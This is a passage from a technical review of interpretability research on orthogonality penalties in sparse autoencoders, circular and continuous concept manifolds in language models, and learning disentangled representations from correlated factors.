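Miller and colleagues first trained a TopK SAE on mathematical text with a penalty on the squared similarities between directions. They then froze the decoder, placed the SAE inside Gemma 2 2B after layer 13, and fine-tuned the model around it with small add-on matrices. Everything the model passed on from that layer had to go through the SAE. They did this with three penalty strengths and, for comparison, with no penalty.

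To test editing, they found 12 latents for male first names and took 30 word problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions. In all 3,960 combinations, they turned off the latent for the name in the problem and turned on one for a different name. The old name almost always disappeared from the answer. The new name appeared 74.9% of the time with the strictest penalty and 62.2% without one. Accuracy on GSM8K didn't change significantly, with or without the swaps. In one case, they replaced the latent for "Mike" with one for aquariums, and the model solved the problem about "Aquaman" instead.

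Other measures of side effects were less clear. The share of the original answer's wording that remained in the same order after a swap was 0.773 with the strictest penalty, 0.763 without one, and lower than both with the two milder penalties. For animals it rose from 0.761 to 0.819, and for locations it stayed about the same. Unchanged accuracy is also a fairly easy test to pass, since the answer to a word problem doesn't depend on whether its main character is named Mike or Jason. Editing a quantity would be a harder test.

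The language model in this experiment learned to work with nearly orthogonal directions because its fine-tuning required them, so the result doesn't show that the original Gemma stores names that way. If anything, the SAE without a penalty had the most overlap. The comparison is still a fair test of the design, since the model without a penalty went through the same fine-tuning. But it supports using orthogonality to build a model that is easier to edit, not to interpret an existing one.

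With the strictest orthogonality penalty, the model used only about two thirds as many latents as it did without one. Some of the reduction in interference may therefore come from having fewer concepts to interfere with each other.

### Penalties that leave some angles alone

OrtSAE treats every close pair as suspect. Several other methods try to be more selective.

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, penalizes directions that are easy to build from shared parts. A small meta-SAE trains alongside the main SAE and tries to rebuild its decoder directions. The penalty for a latent is

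exp(−e/σ²)

where e is the squared error of the meta-SAE's attempt and σ² sets how quickly the penalty falls as the error grows. The main experiment used 20,480 latents and 1,800 meta-latents on GPT-2 large. With so few meta-latents, the meta-SAE has to concentrate on directions that many latents share. An isolated pair like Spanish and Portuguese would probably escape most of the penalty, but a large family of similar languages might not.

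At the best setting, the average correlation between latents' firing fell by 7.5%, and reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. An automated score for how well descriptions matched latents rose from 0.230 to 0.248. Some splits look sensible. For example, the ordinary SAE had one latent for "too", while the new one separated "too hot" from "me too". But less co-firing isn't always an improvement, since latents for "airplane" and "sky" ought to fire together. With a penalty weight about three times as large, co-firing increased and reconstruction error rose by 13% to 20%. Levinson suggests that too strong a penalty separates directions even when they have something real in common.

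*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) penalizes pairs of latents only when both are active on the same input and their similarity exceeds a set margin. In the 60-degree example, Spanish and Portuguese never occur together, so they would incur no penalty. The method also replaces the encoder with a separate optimization for each input, so its results don't isolate the effect of the penalty. Across four vision and language settings, its decoder directions agreed 17.6% better between training runs than the average for six other SAE designs. The method recovered artificial concepts almost perfectly, but those concepts had random directions and occurred independently, so the test did not include related concepts.

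*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) applies the penalty only to the top-level latents, which represent general concepts such as "dog". Each top-level latent has its own small SAE for specific cases such as "corgi", and these specific latents can be active only when their parent is. The paper uses a *bi-orthogonality* penalty, which pushes each top-level latent's encoder direction to be orthogonal to every other top-level latent's decoder direction. Two decoder directions can still be at an acute angle to each other. The probes that separated "cat" from "happy" in the first section satisfy bi-orthogonality exactly.

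Whenever the decoder directions are linearly independent, some choice of encoder makes the bi-orthogonality penalty zero, even if the dictionary is wrong. In the absorption example, the encoder directions p − c and √2c do this for the absorbing dictionary. The penalty used by Choi and colleagues also misses absorption, but for a different reason, which is that a parent latent never fires with the child that absorbs it.

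| Penalty | True pair at 60 degrees, never present together | Parent and child with full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| OrtSAE | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Only latents active together | 0 | 0 |
| Bi-orthogonality | 0 | 0 |
| Decomposability (MetaSAE) | High if the meta-SAE can rebuild both | High if the meta-SAE can rebuild both |

The two cases are hard to tell apart because both involve similar directions that never fire together. Distinguishing them requires outside information about when the parent concept is present, such as the labeled words in the first-letter test.

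The hierarchical SAE had less absorption than a standard one, and its absorption grew more slowly as the dictionary got larger. Its structure probably explains this, because a specific latent can't be active without its parent. Muchane and colleagues are unsure whether the orthogonality penalty achieves its purpose of making latents combine more cleanly. They found it useful mainly for keeping latents from falling out of use.

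A final option is to leave angles unpenalized and change how the SAE selects latents. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa et al., 2025) presents an SAE based on *matching pursuit*, which selects the latent that best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder. The remainder is always orthogonal to the direction just removed, so the next latent tends to add something new. The goal is *conditional orthogonality*, in which concepts at different levels of a hierarchy are orthogonal but concepts at the same level can have any angle. For example, "corgi" and "greyhound" could be close, while the part that distinguishes a corgi from other dogs would be orthogonal to "dog".

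The experiment used 20 artificial concepts (11 parents, three of which had three children each) and varied the similarity between concepts at the same level. Standard SAEs kept these similarities but absorbed parents into children. The Matryoshka SAE avoided absorption but gave siblings negative similarities that the true directions didn't have. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered both the similarities and the hierarchy when similarity was low or moderate, but not when it was high. On vision models, the latents in its full dictionary overlapped more than those in standard SAEs, but the latents it used together overlapped less.

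The artificial hierarchy had exactly the geometry that the method assumes, so this success needs support from other data. The selection rule also allows absorption. In the parent-and-child example, the absorbing dictionary would still reconstruct every input exactly, and would need one step instead of two when both concepts are present. This may help explain why matching-pursuit SAEs did poorly at recovering concepts in *SynthSAEBench*.

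## What becomes of concepts that form a circle or a continuous range?

Each SAE latent has a single fixed direction, whatever angles the SAE allows between latents. This suits a concept that is either present or absent, or that varies only in strength. But a concept such as the day of the week or the temperature takes different values, and a network may use a different direction for each value. In that case, the activation moves along a curve or over a curved surface as the value changes. Researchers call this curve or surface a *concept manifold*.

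### Weekdays and character counts

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the best-known example, a circle of weekdays, in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*). They grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In one group, the seven days lay around a circle in calendar order. The months formed another circle, and so did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

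A circle lies in a plane but does not split into two ordinary concepts, one per axis. Engels and colleagues call a representation *irreducible* if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might split in the first way, and dog breeds in the second. A circle splits in neither way because its coordinates satisfy x² + y² = 1, so one coordinate determines the other up to sign.

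The models also use the circle. Mistral correctly answered 31 of 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is". The researchers changed the day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lay along a twisting curve, with 95% of their variance in six dimensions. Replacing only this six-dimensional part with the average for another count changed where the model broke the line.

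A curve is a good compromise for storing a number such as the count of characters in a line of text. Along a straight line, 150 counts would need either very long vectors or tiny gaps between neighbors, while 150 orthogonal directions would take up far too many dimensions. The curve also makes it easy to compare the count with the line width. One attention head (a component that moves information between words) rotates the curve for the character count until it lines up, at a small offset, with the curve for the line width. The dot product of the count and width vectors is then largest when the line of text is nearly full.

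### Covering a circle with straight directions

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, point out that standard SAEs split even a straight axis with opposite ends, such as male and female, into two latents, because activations can't be negative. Their SAE keeps the K activations with the largest absolute values, positive or negative, so one latent can be positive for "man" and negative for "woman". On four language models, it reconstructed activations better than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs at most sparsity levels. Steering Qwen3 4B towards safer answers with it raised a safety score from 17.0 to 81.3, compared with 78.2 for TopK, and did slightly less damage than TopK to the model's general knowledge.

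The comparison somewhat favors AbsTopK. A signed latent covers two opposite directions, so a dictionary of the same size can represent twice as many directions. One of the largest gains was on spurious correlation removal, a score that Chanin later advised against using. Opposite directions also don't always represent opposite concepts. A network short of space could store two unrelated concepts at opposite ends of one dimension, and a signed latent would merge them.

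Circles remain difficult even when activations can be negative. Two signed latents along the plane's axes can reconstruct every point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle of radius 1. Four non-negative latents, one for each direction along each axis, can do the same. Either way, two latents are active at nearly every point, and the average L1 norm is 4/π, about 1.27.

Now suppose that n non-negative latents are evenly spaced around the circle, and that each point uses the two nearest to it. The reconstruction is still exact with two active latents, but the average L1 becomes

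(n/π) tan(π/n)

Reconstructing a point on a unit circle takes an average total activation of 1.27 with 4 evenly spaced latents, 1.05 with 8 and 1.006 with 24. The total falls because the two active directions get closer to the point they reconstruct, so less of their activation cancels out. An L1 penalty therefore always favors more latents with narrower ranges.

If only one latent can be active at a time, the SAE has to cut the circle into arcs, with a latent at the center of each. The reconstruction then loses 18% of the squared length with 4 latents, 5% with 8 and 0.6% with 24. If each active latent adds 0.1 to the loss, using one latent per point gives a lower loss than using two once there are at least six latents.

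An SAE can represent the circle of days of the week with a few latents that span the circle's plane, but then no latent stands for a particular day. It can also use many latents that each cover an arc, though none of these stands for the day of the week in general. Engels and colleagues argue that sparsity pushes SAEs towards the second option, which is why they looked for circles among groups of similar latents.

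An orthogonality penalty has the opposite effect. OrtSAE's penalty is 0.93 for the 24 evenly spaced latents but zero for the four axis latents, because it does not penalize opposite directions. In principle, it could therefore keep a circle from being split into many latents.

### The regions that latents can detect

An SAE's design also affects how its latents divide a manifold. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) defines a latent's *receptive field* as the set of activations on which it fires. The first section described receptive fields with flat boundaries and ones shaped like wedges. The paper also considers a third type, based on distance, and uses it in a new SAE called SpaDE.

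| Design | Where a latent fires | Concepts it suits | Can the number of active latents vary by input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | Those a flat boundary can isolate | Yes |
| TopK | In wedges around the origin | Those that differ in angle and have equal numbers of dimensions | No |
| SpaDE | Near a particular point | Those far apart from each other | Yes |

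On a perfect circle, each kind of region can pick out an arc. The regions differ when the distance from the center also varies, as it does for weekdays. A ReLU latent that fires when an activation extends more than 0.9 along a given direction covers 52 degrees of a circle of radius 1, or about one weekday. At radius 2 it covers 127 degrees, or about two and a half weekdays, and below radius 0.9 it never fires. A TopK latent without biases covers the same range of angles at every radius.

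TopK SAEs have trouble when concepts need different numbers of latents. Hindupur and colleagues generated five clusters, with dimensions ranging from 6 to 126. TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when K was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. The other SAE designs used more latents for clusters with more dimensions.

SpaDE (short for "sparsemax distance encoder") gives each latent i a point wᵢ, called a prototype, and computes

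z = sparsemax(−λd), where dᵢ = ‖x − wᵢ‖²

The sparsemax function returns the list of non-negative numbers adding up to 1 that is nearest to its input, and many of these numbers are usually zero. A latent therefore fires when the activation is close to its prototype compared with the other prototypes, and a larger λ leaves fewer latents active.

On two-dimensional clusters, SpaDE had latents with a perfect F1 score even for the cluster that no flat boundary could isolate. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored at most 0.5 on that cluster. On activations from the vision model DINOv2, SpaDE's best latents perfectly identified four of ten image classes, including gas pumps and French horns.

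But Hindupur and colleagues tested only concepts that exclude each other. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that prototypes can't separate concepts that occur together. If an activation is the sum of a weekday and a temperature, the prototypes have to lie near sums such as "cold Monday", because that's where the data are. Covering every combination of 7 weekdays and 10 temperatures takes 70 prototypes but only 17 ordinary latents, because the latents' contributions add up. The prototype method, SpaDE, also explained only about 62% of the variance in activations from Llama 3.1 8B, compared with at least 84% for the ordinary SAEs.

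### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues describe three ways in which ordinary latents can represent a manifold:

- *Capture* means that one small group of latents reconstructs the whole manifold. The group can have no more latents than the flat space containing the manifold has dimensions, which is two for a circle and three for a sphere.
- *Shattering* means that different latents fire on different parts of the manifold, with little overlap.
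- *Dilution* means that several latents fire at each point, and the active set gradually changes along the manifold. Many latents overlap, but no small group accounts for the whole.

Formally, a group S captures a manifold to precision ε if

‖x − Σ zᵢ(x) dᵢ‖ ≤ ε

for every point x on the manifold, where the sum runs over the latents in S and dᵢ is a decoder direction. The size limit is too strict for ordinary SAEs, because a circle centered on the origin needs at least three non-negative latents.

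They prove that capture occurs if k latents exactly span the manifold's k dimensions, the reconstruction error is low, and the dictionary's coherence is below 1/(2k − 1), which is one third for a circle. The proof assumes an ideal procedure for choosing the active latents, which a trained encoder may not match. L1 also encourages solutions that violate the coherence condition, since neighbors among 24 latents evenly spaced around the circle have a cosine similarity of 0.97.

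To test these ideas, the team built artificial activations from 48 known manifolds, six versions each of eight shapes such as circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each activation was a 128-dimensional sum of points from four manifolds. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and values of K from 3 to 25. For each manifold, they picked the few latents whose directions fitted it best and measured how much of its contribution to the activations those latents reconstructed.

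The SAE captured the manifolds best when K, the number of active latents, was near 4, the number of manifolds present. With fewer active latents, it split manifolds across unrelated groups. With more, many redundant latents fired at each point.

Four active latents can't fully capture a typical input, because the four shapes in it have about 2.6 dimensions each on average, or about 10.5 together. The peak at K = 4 must therefore reflect partial capture, and it doesn't show that K should equal the number of concepts present. Judged by how cleanly latents fall into groups that match the true manifolds, the best K was between about 8 and 16, a range that includes 10.5.

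The team also trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and examined manifolds for colors, ages, temperatures, years and other concepts. The reconstruction of a manifold kept improving as they added latents well beyond its number of dimensions, so they concluded that these SAEs dilute manifolds. For years, most SAEs had some latents that tracked the last digit, firing every ten years, and others that tracked the decade. Goodfire, the company where many of the researchers work, gives an example from temperature in its summary, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* A latent labeled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end of the range, and one about extreme heat fires at the other. Both labels are accurate, but a reader couldn't tell from either one that the two latents belong to the same scale.

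Manifolds may also explain why SAEs often learn different latents when retrained. In the circle example, rotating all the evenly spaced latents by the same angle leaves the loss unchanged, so training can produce any of these rotated sets. The SAE designs trained on Llama learned quite different directions, but their codes for points on the same manifold were closely aligned.

### Finding the groups afterwards

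If a manifold is spread over many latents, one can try to find the whole group. Engels and colleagues did this by comparing decoder directions. But latents that span a manifold may be orthogonal, and latents at opposite ends of a range may have little similarity, so Bhalla and colleagues looked at which latents fire together. They set sᵢ to 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't, then fitted an *Ising model*, originally a model of magnets:

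p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

Here hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between latents i and j after controlling for the others. Latents that capture a manifold together have positive links, and latents that shatter it have negative links because they exclude each other. Dilution produces a mixture of positive and negative links. The method groups latents with strong links of either sign.

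One study compared five measures of similarity on nine Llama latents, three each for colors, days and temperature. The Ising links and a simpler measure of how often latents fire together separated the three groups most clearly, while decoder similarity did not separate them. In a full SAE, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, color and political bias, and found a new group for uncertainty in scientific measurements.

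The test covered only nine latents, and Bhalla and colleagues call the approach an unreliable workaround because diluted latents give mixed signals. Correlated concepts are also a problem. The Ising model removes indirect links, but "airplane" and "sky" would probably still be directly linked, and the firing pattern doesn't show whether two linked latents represent parts of one manifold or two concepts that often occur together.

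### Can manifolds use up the dictionary?

Since L1 always favors more latents on a circle, a manifold that occurs often could take latents away from rare concepts. Suppose a circle is present on 5% of inputs and the L1 weight is 0.1. Going from 8 to 24 latents then lowers the average loss by about 0.000015 per added latent. A latent for a separate concept of strength 1 would lower the loss more only if that concept occurred on at least about one in 59,000 inputs.

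Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, analyze this competition in general. They assume that the i-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a concept with n latents is proportional to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the number of concepts that an SAE with N latents finds grows only as

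N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, ten times as many latents would find only five times as many concepts. In one simulation, the most common concept was a manifold and all the others were either present or absent. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million concepts, because most of its latents represented the manifold.

It's unclear whether this happens in practice. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on spheres where every point had the same length, the SAEs could use thousands of latents on some spheres. When the length also varied, which they consider more realistic, extra latents stopped helping after about two per dimension, which for a circle means the four axis latents. This may be because they used ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, where a latent's boundary that cuts off the right arc at one radius cuts off the wrong one at another. TopK latents don't have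 this limitation, so the reassuring result may not apply to them.

Real dictionaries show little sign of the problem. Latents crowded onto a small manifold should have nearly parallel neighbors, but very few latents in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B did. In one of these SAEs, whenever a latent had a neighbor above 0.97 in cosine similarity, that neighbor had stopped firing altogether. Close neighbors were more common in an image model, though some may just be duplicates.

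### Are local latents a wrong description?

For weekdays, one latent per day may well be correct. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that positions between days represent the time of day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a clock time moved a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar shifts. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far in a direction off the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours.

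Uncertainty between two days didn't fill the gaps either, because it moved the activation towards the center of the circle rather than around it. When the researchers steered the model around the circle from layer 2, its output changed in steps, with little change near each of the seven days. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle. An SAE that splits the circle into seven latents would describe this accurately, and an orthogonality penalty that pushed it to span the plane would make the description worse.

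Gupta and colleagues limit this conclusion to weekdays, which are discrete, but one of their results weakens the evidence for other manifolds. Bhalla and colleagues moved Llama's layer 19 activations between values such as temperatures, and took the smooth changes in output as evidence that the model uses the manifold. But Gupta and colleagues found that steering around the weekday circle at layer 28 also changed the output smoothly. A smooth response to steering in a later layer therefore doesn't show that the values in between represent anything in the model.

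Local latents can be accurate for continuous concepts too. In the character-counting study, ten latents covered the curve, each firing over a range such as 35 to 55 characters. With two or three active at a time, they closely reproduced all 150 average positions, with slight kinks near the latents' directions. Gurnee and colleagues treat the latents and the curve as two valid descriptions of the same thing. They found the latents first, then found the curve after noticing that several latents were active at once.

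Describing the line-break mechanism in terms of latents incurs what they call a "complexity tax". That description involves many small parts and the connections between them, whereas the geometric account needs two curves and a rotation. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah distinguishes this loss of simplicity from a loss of faithfulness. The geometric account, however, takes a lot of researchers' time and works best for quantities that someone already knows how to measure.

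This defense applies to the whole group of latents, but people usually read and edit latents one at a time. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, which repeats the counting study on openly available models, reports that automatic labels often miss the role latents play in counting. Editing a single latent can also move an activation off the manifold. Suppose the weekdays lie on a circle of radius 1, and someone adds the "Thursday" direction at full strength to an activation for Wednesday. The result points midway between the two days and lies 1.8 times as far from the center as either. Getting Thursday also requires turning off "Wednesday", and the editor has to know that the two latents belong to the same group to do that.

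## What happens when a model is trained to make correlated factors independent?

The smoking and drinking example showed that an independence penalty can be high for the correct code when factors are correlated. Most research on disentangled representations has avoided this problem by using artificial images whose factors vary independently. In real data, factors are often correlated. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager et al., 2021) gives the example of foot length and height. Tall people tend to have long feet, but we can easily imagine a tall person with small feet.

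### Total correlation

The standard model in this research is the *variational autoencoder* (VAE). Its encoder turns an input x into a probability distribution over short codes z, and its decoder rebuilds the input from a code drawn from that distribution. Training minimises

−E[log p(x|z)] + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the encoder's distribution differs from a fixed prior p(z). This prior is usually *factorised*, meaning that the latents are independent under it.

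Averaged over the dataset, the second term has three parts: the information that the code carries about the input, the mismatch between each latent's distribution and its prior, and the *total correlation*,

TC(z) = KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁)q(z₂)…q(zₙ))

where q(z) is the distribution of codes across the dataset. Total correlation is zero exactly when the latents are independent. The β-TCVAE and FactorVAE methods add an extra penalty on this part.

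Suppose foot length s₁ and height s₂ are normally distributed with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. A code with one latent for each has a total correlation of −½ ln(1 − 0.8²), or about 0.51 nats (a unit of information equal to 1.44 bits). Now consider the normalised sum and difference:

u₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√3.6

u₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√0.4

The mixed variables also have variance 1, but they are independent, so their total correlation is zero. A decoder can recover s₁ and s₂ from them exactly, so reconstruction is as good as with the true code. The mixed code therefore has a lower total loss than the true one at any positive penalty weight.

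The mixed code is easy to misread. Its first latent is overall size, and its second is foot length relative to height. The size latent has a correlation of 0.95 with foot length, so someone who checked it only against foot length would probably label it "foot length", even though increasing it would also make the person taller.

### A bias against the correct code

The factorised prior can lead a model to mix correlated factors even without the extra penalty. Träuble and colleagues proved that if the true factors are correlated and the prior is factorised, a model can match the distribution of the data only if its latents mix the factors. The proof assumes that a smooth, invertible map can turn the true factors into independent ones, as taking their sum and difference does here. A disentangled model with independent latents would generate tall people with tiny feet too often, and so give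 too little probability to the people who actually exist. If each picture determines the two factors exactly, this lowers the average log-likelihood by 0.51 nats per picture in the example, which equals the total correlation.

When factors are correlated, an objective that rewards independence scores the correct code below some wrong ones. This is worse than the ambiguity that Locatello and colleagues found for independent factors, where the correct code scored the same as infinitely many wrong ones.

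Labels may not be enough to reverse the result. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning*, studied a loss of the form

L_gen + λL_sup

where L_gen measures how well the model fits the data and L_sup measures how far the latents are from labels of the true factors. They proved that with causally related factors and an independent prior, some entangled model has a lower loss than any disentangled one unless λ is large enough. In the foot-and-height example, with squared error on the labels, the correct code has an L_gen of 0.51 and an L_sup of 0. The best independent code has an L_gen of 0 and an L_sup of 0.42, so it wins whenever λ is below about 1.2.

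A larger λ doesn't fully solve the problem, because a compromise between the two codes can have a lower total loss than either. As with hedging, a small amount of mixing always lowers the total loss. At λ = 5, the loss in this example is lowest when the first latent is about 1.11 times foot length minus 0.15 times height.

Shen and colleagues replace the independent prior with a structural causal model, which lets latents depend on each other. The correct code then minimises both loss terms at once. But the method requires labels for the factors and at least a causal ordering of them.

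### What trained models encoded

What a model learns depends on its architecture and optimizer as well as its loss, so a proof about the best possible loss isn't enough to predict the result of training. Träuble and colleagues therefore trained 2,880 models without labels, using six VAE methods on artificial images with one correlated pair of factors at a time. In Shapes3D, which shows a single object in a colored room, they correlated the object's size with the viewing angle. In dSprites, which shows flat shapes, they correlated orientation with horizontal position, and in MPI3D they correlated two movements of a robot arm.

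They sampled the two factors with probability

p(c₁, c₂) ∝ exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)²/2σ²)

where α puts the factors on the same scale and σ is a fraction of their range. A smaller σ means a stronger correlation. For factors with many evenly spaced values, σ = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 give correlations of roughly 0.77, 0.40 and 0.16. The team then scored how hard it was to separate each pair of factors using the latents, with higher scores meaning more mixing:

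| Dataset | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, correlated pair | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Shapes3D, median of other pairs | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| dSprites, correlated pair | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| dSprites, median of other pairs | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D, correlated pair | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| MPI3D, median of other pairs | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

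The effect was large on Shapes3D and fairly small on the other two datasets, where the models separated factors less well to begin with. Weak correlations did little harm on any of the three datasets.

On Shapes3D, the latents resembled the sum and difference in the worked example. At σ = 0.2, even the model with the best disentanglement score among 180 models had one latent that changed size and angle together, along the line of the correlation, and another that changed them in opposite directions. Standard scores that average over all factors could hide this, because the other factors were separated well.

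The model still encoded both size and angle, though. It could reconstruct combinations of the two that never occurred in training, and the codes for these combinations continued the pattern of the training codes. This suggests that a simple correction might be enough. Träuble and colleagues used linear regression on 100 labeled images to predict size and angle from the two mixed latents. Replacing the latents with these predictions reduced the mixing score from 0.38 to 0.17 at σ = 0.2, and from 0.26 to 0.10 at σ = 0.4. Using 10,000 labels only reduced the score at σ = 0.2 to 0.15. The linear correction failed when the mixing involved more than two latents, or when a factor such as color had no natural order.

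Another remedy needs no labels. The team trained models on pairs of images that differed in exactly one factor, without labeling which one. The method estimates which latents the two images share and forces them to be equal. This often gave perfect disentanglement scores, even when the factors were strongly correlated. The pairs show directly that one factor can change while the others stay fixed, which statistics of single images don't show. Such pairs might come from neighboring video frames, but they are harder to get for attributes like a person's sex or age.

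### Independence fails even with full labels

Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) proved in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* that an independence penalty can be harmful even when every example is labeled. They measured dependence with *mutual information*, which equals total correlation when there are only two latents. If two factors share information and their latents share none, at least one latent must be missing information about its own factor. This is because, if each latent fully determined its factor, the latents would share at least as much information as the factors do.

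In the foot-and-height example, no pair of independent linear latents can explain more than 80% of the variance in the two factors on average. Funke and colleagues worked out a similar case with noisy observations, training on factors with a correlation of 0.8 and testing on uncorrelated ones.

| Training objective | Variance explained, correlated data | Variance explained, uncorrelated data |
|---|---|---|
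| Labels only | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Labels and independent latents | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Labels and conditionally independent latents | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Training on labels alone also mixes the factors a little. When a measurement of height is noisy, foot length helps predict height, so the model uses both, which is useful until the correlation changes.

The last row uses *conditional mutual information*. It requires the latents to be independent among examples with the same value of s₁, and again among examples with the same value of s₂. The true code meets this condition because, among people with the same foot length, the foot-length latent doesn't vary (apart from noise) and so carries no information about the height latent. The sum and difference fail because both depend on height among those people. The condition allows any correlation that comes from the factors themselves and removes only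 the rest.

To apply this to neural networks, Funke and colleagues group the examples in a batch that share a value of one attribute. Within each group, they shuffle the other attributes' latents between examples. They train a second network to distinguish real codes from shuffled ones, and they train the encoder to make the two indistinguishable.

One test of the conditional method used photographs of faces in which "male" and "smiling" had a correlation of 0.8, so most of the men smiled and most of the women didn't. A classifier trained only on labels failed to recognize 49% of the rare non-smiling men, compared with 25% for the conditional method. A classifier with an unconditional independence penalty did fairly well when the correlation was reversed, but poorly on faces with the same correlation as the training data.

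The shuffling works only for attributes with discrete values. A bigger limitation is that someone has to name and label the attributes first, although the method still helped with only some labels available. The method is therefore more useful for keeping a known attribute, such as sex, out of a prediction than for discovering what a model represents.

### Requiring only that every combination be possible

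*Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) weakens the independence assumption instead of adding labels. The *support* of a distribution is the set of values that can occur. It is *factorised* if every value of one latent can occur with every value of the others, however rarely. For example, cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, but a cow on sand is possible.

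For each pair of latents, the penalty works like this:

1. List the codes in a batch, keeping only these two latents.
2. Form every combination of a value of the first latent with a value of the second, including combinations that no input in the batch has.
3. Find the distance from each combination to the nearest real code.
4. Take the largest of these distances as the penalty for the pair.

Suppose "cow or camel" and "grass or sand" are each coded as 0 or 1. The codes (0, 0) and (1, 1) each occur on 45% of pictures, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) on 5% each. The support penalty for the true code is zero if the batch includes all four combinations. If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, some combinations of its values match no picture, and the penalty rises to 0.71. Total correlation favors the rotated code instead, at 0.33 nats compared with 0.37 for the true code.

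Roth and colleagues measured disentanglement with a score that is high when each latent helps to predict only one factor, with a maximum of 100. Adding the support penalty to a β-VAE, which is a VAE with a heavier weight on the second term of its loss, gave these median scores on uncorrelated test images:

| Dataset and training correlation | β-VAE | With support penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, none | 70.7 | 91.2 |
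| Shapes3D, one pair | 71.6 | 80.9 |
| Shapes3D, three pairs | 37.1 | 47.9 |
| Shapes3D, one factor correlated with all others | 38.0 | 63.5 |
| dSprites, none | 32.2 | 49.9 |
| dSprites, one pair | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| MPI3D, none | 25.6 | 32.8 |
| MPI3D, three pairs | 11.6 | 14.3 |

The penalty helped in every case, but scores of 14.3 and 19.7 are still very low. The method was also still sensitive to correlation, since its score on Shapes3D fell by almost half with three correlated pairs. One likely reason is that the assumption no longer held in practice. The correlated pairs had σ = 0.1, which makes the most extreme mismatches about 10²² times less likely than perfect matches, so no training set would contain them.

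The assumption fails when one concept implies another. If "animal" and "mammal" are each coded as 0 or 1, the combination (0, 1) never occurs, so the true code has a penalty of 1. A single latent with the values "not an animal", "other animal" and "mammal" has no penalty if the second latent stays constant, so the method favors merging the two concepts. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that requiring every combination of all the factors may be too much, which is one reason they look only at pairs. But looking only at pairs doesn't help when the impossible combination involves just two factors, as it does here.

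The support criterion has a different weakness in the foot-and-height example. Normal distributions are unbounded, so every combination of values is possible for both the true code and the mixed one. With unlimited data, the criterion can't distinguish them.

### Recombining parts of images

Jung, Lee and Hong (2025), in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, apply the same idea by exchanging latents between images. They encode two images, build a new code by taking each latent from one image or the other, and decode it. One loss uses a separately trained image generator to measure how realistic the decoded image is. Another encodes that image again and measures how well the result matches the code it was decoded from. If a latent mixes size with viewing angle, exchanging it should tend to produce images that are unrealistic or don't match their codes.

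On Shapes3D, Jung and colleagues' method had a disentanglement score of 0.837 with no correlation and 0.798, 0.806 and 0.801 with one, two and three correlated pairs at σ = 0.1. The drop was much smaller than for the support penalty, but the comparison isn't fair because Jung and colleagues used a more powerful decoder and larger latents, and ran no other methods on the correlated data.

It's also unclear why the method should resist correlation. Exchanging the correct latents produces large objects at angles where the training images have only small ones, and a generator trained on the same correlated images should score these as unrealistic. Such generators can often produce new combinations of familiar parts, which may be why the method still works. If so, its success depends on how the generator generalizes.

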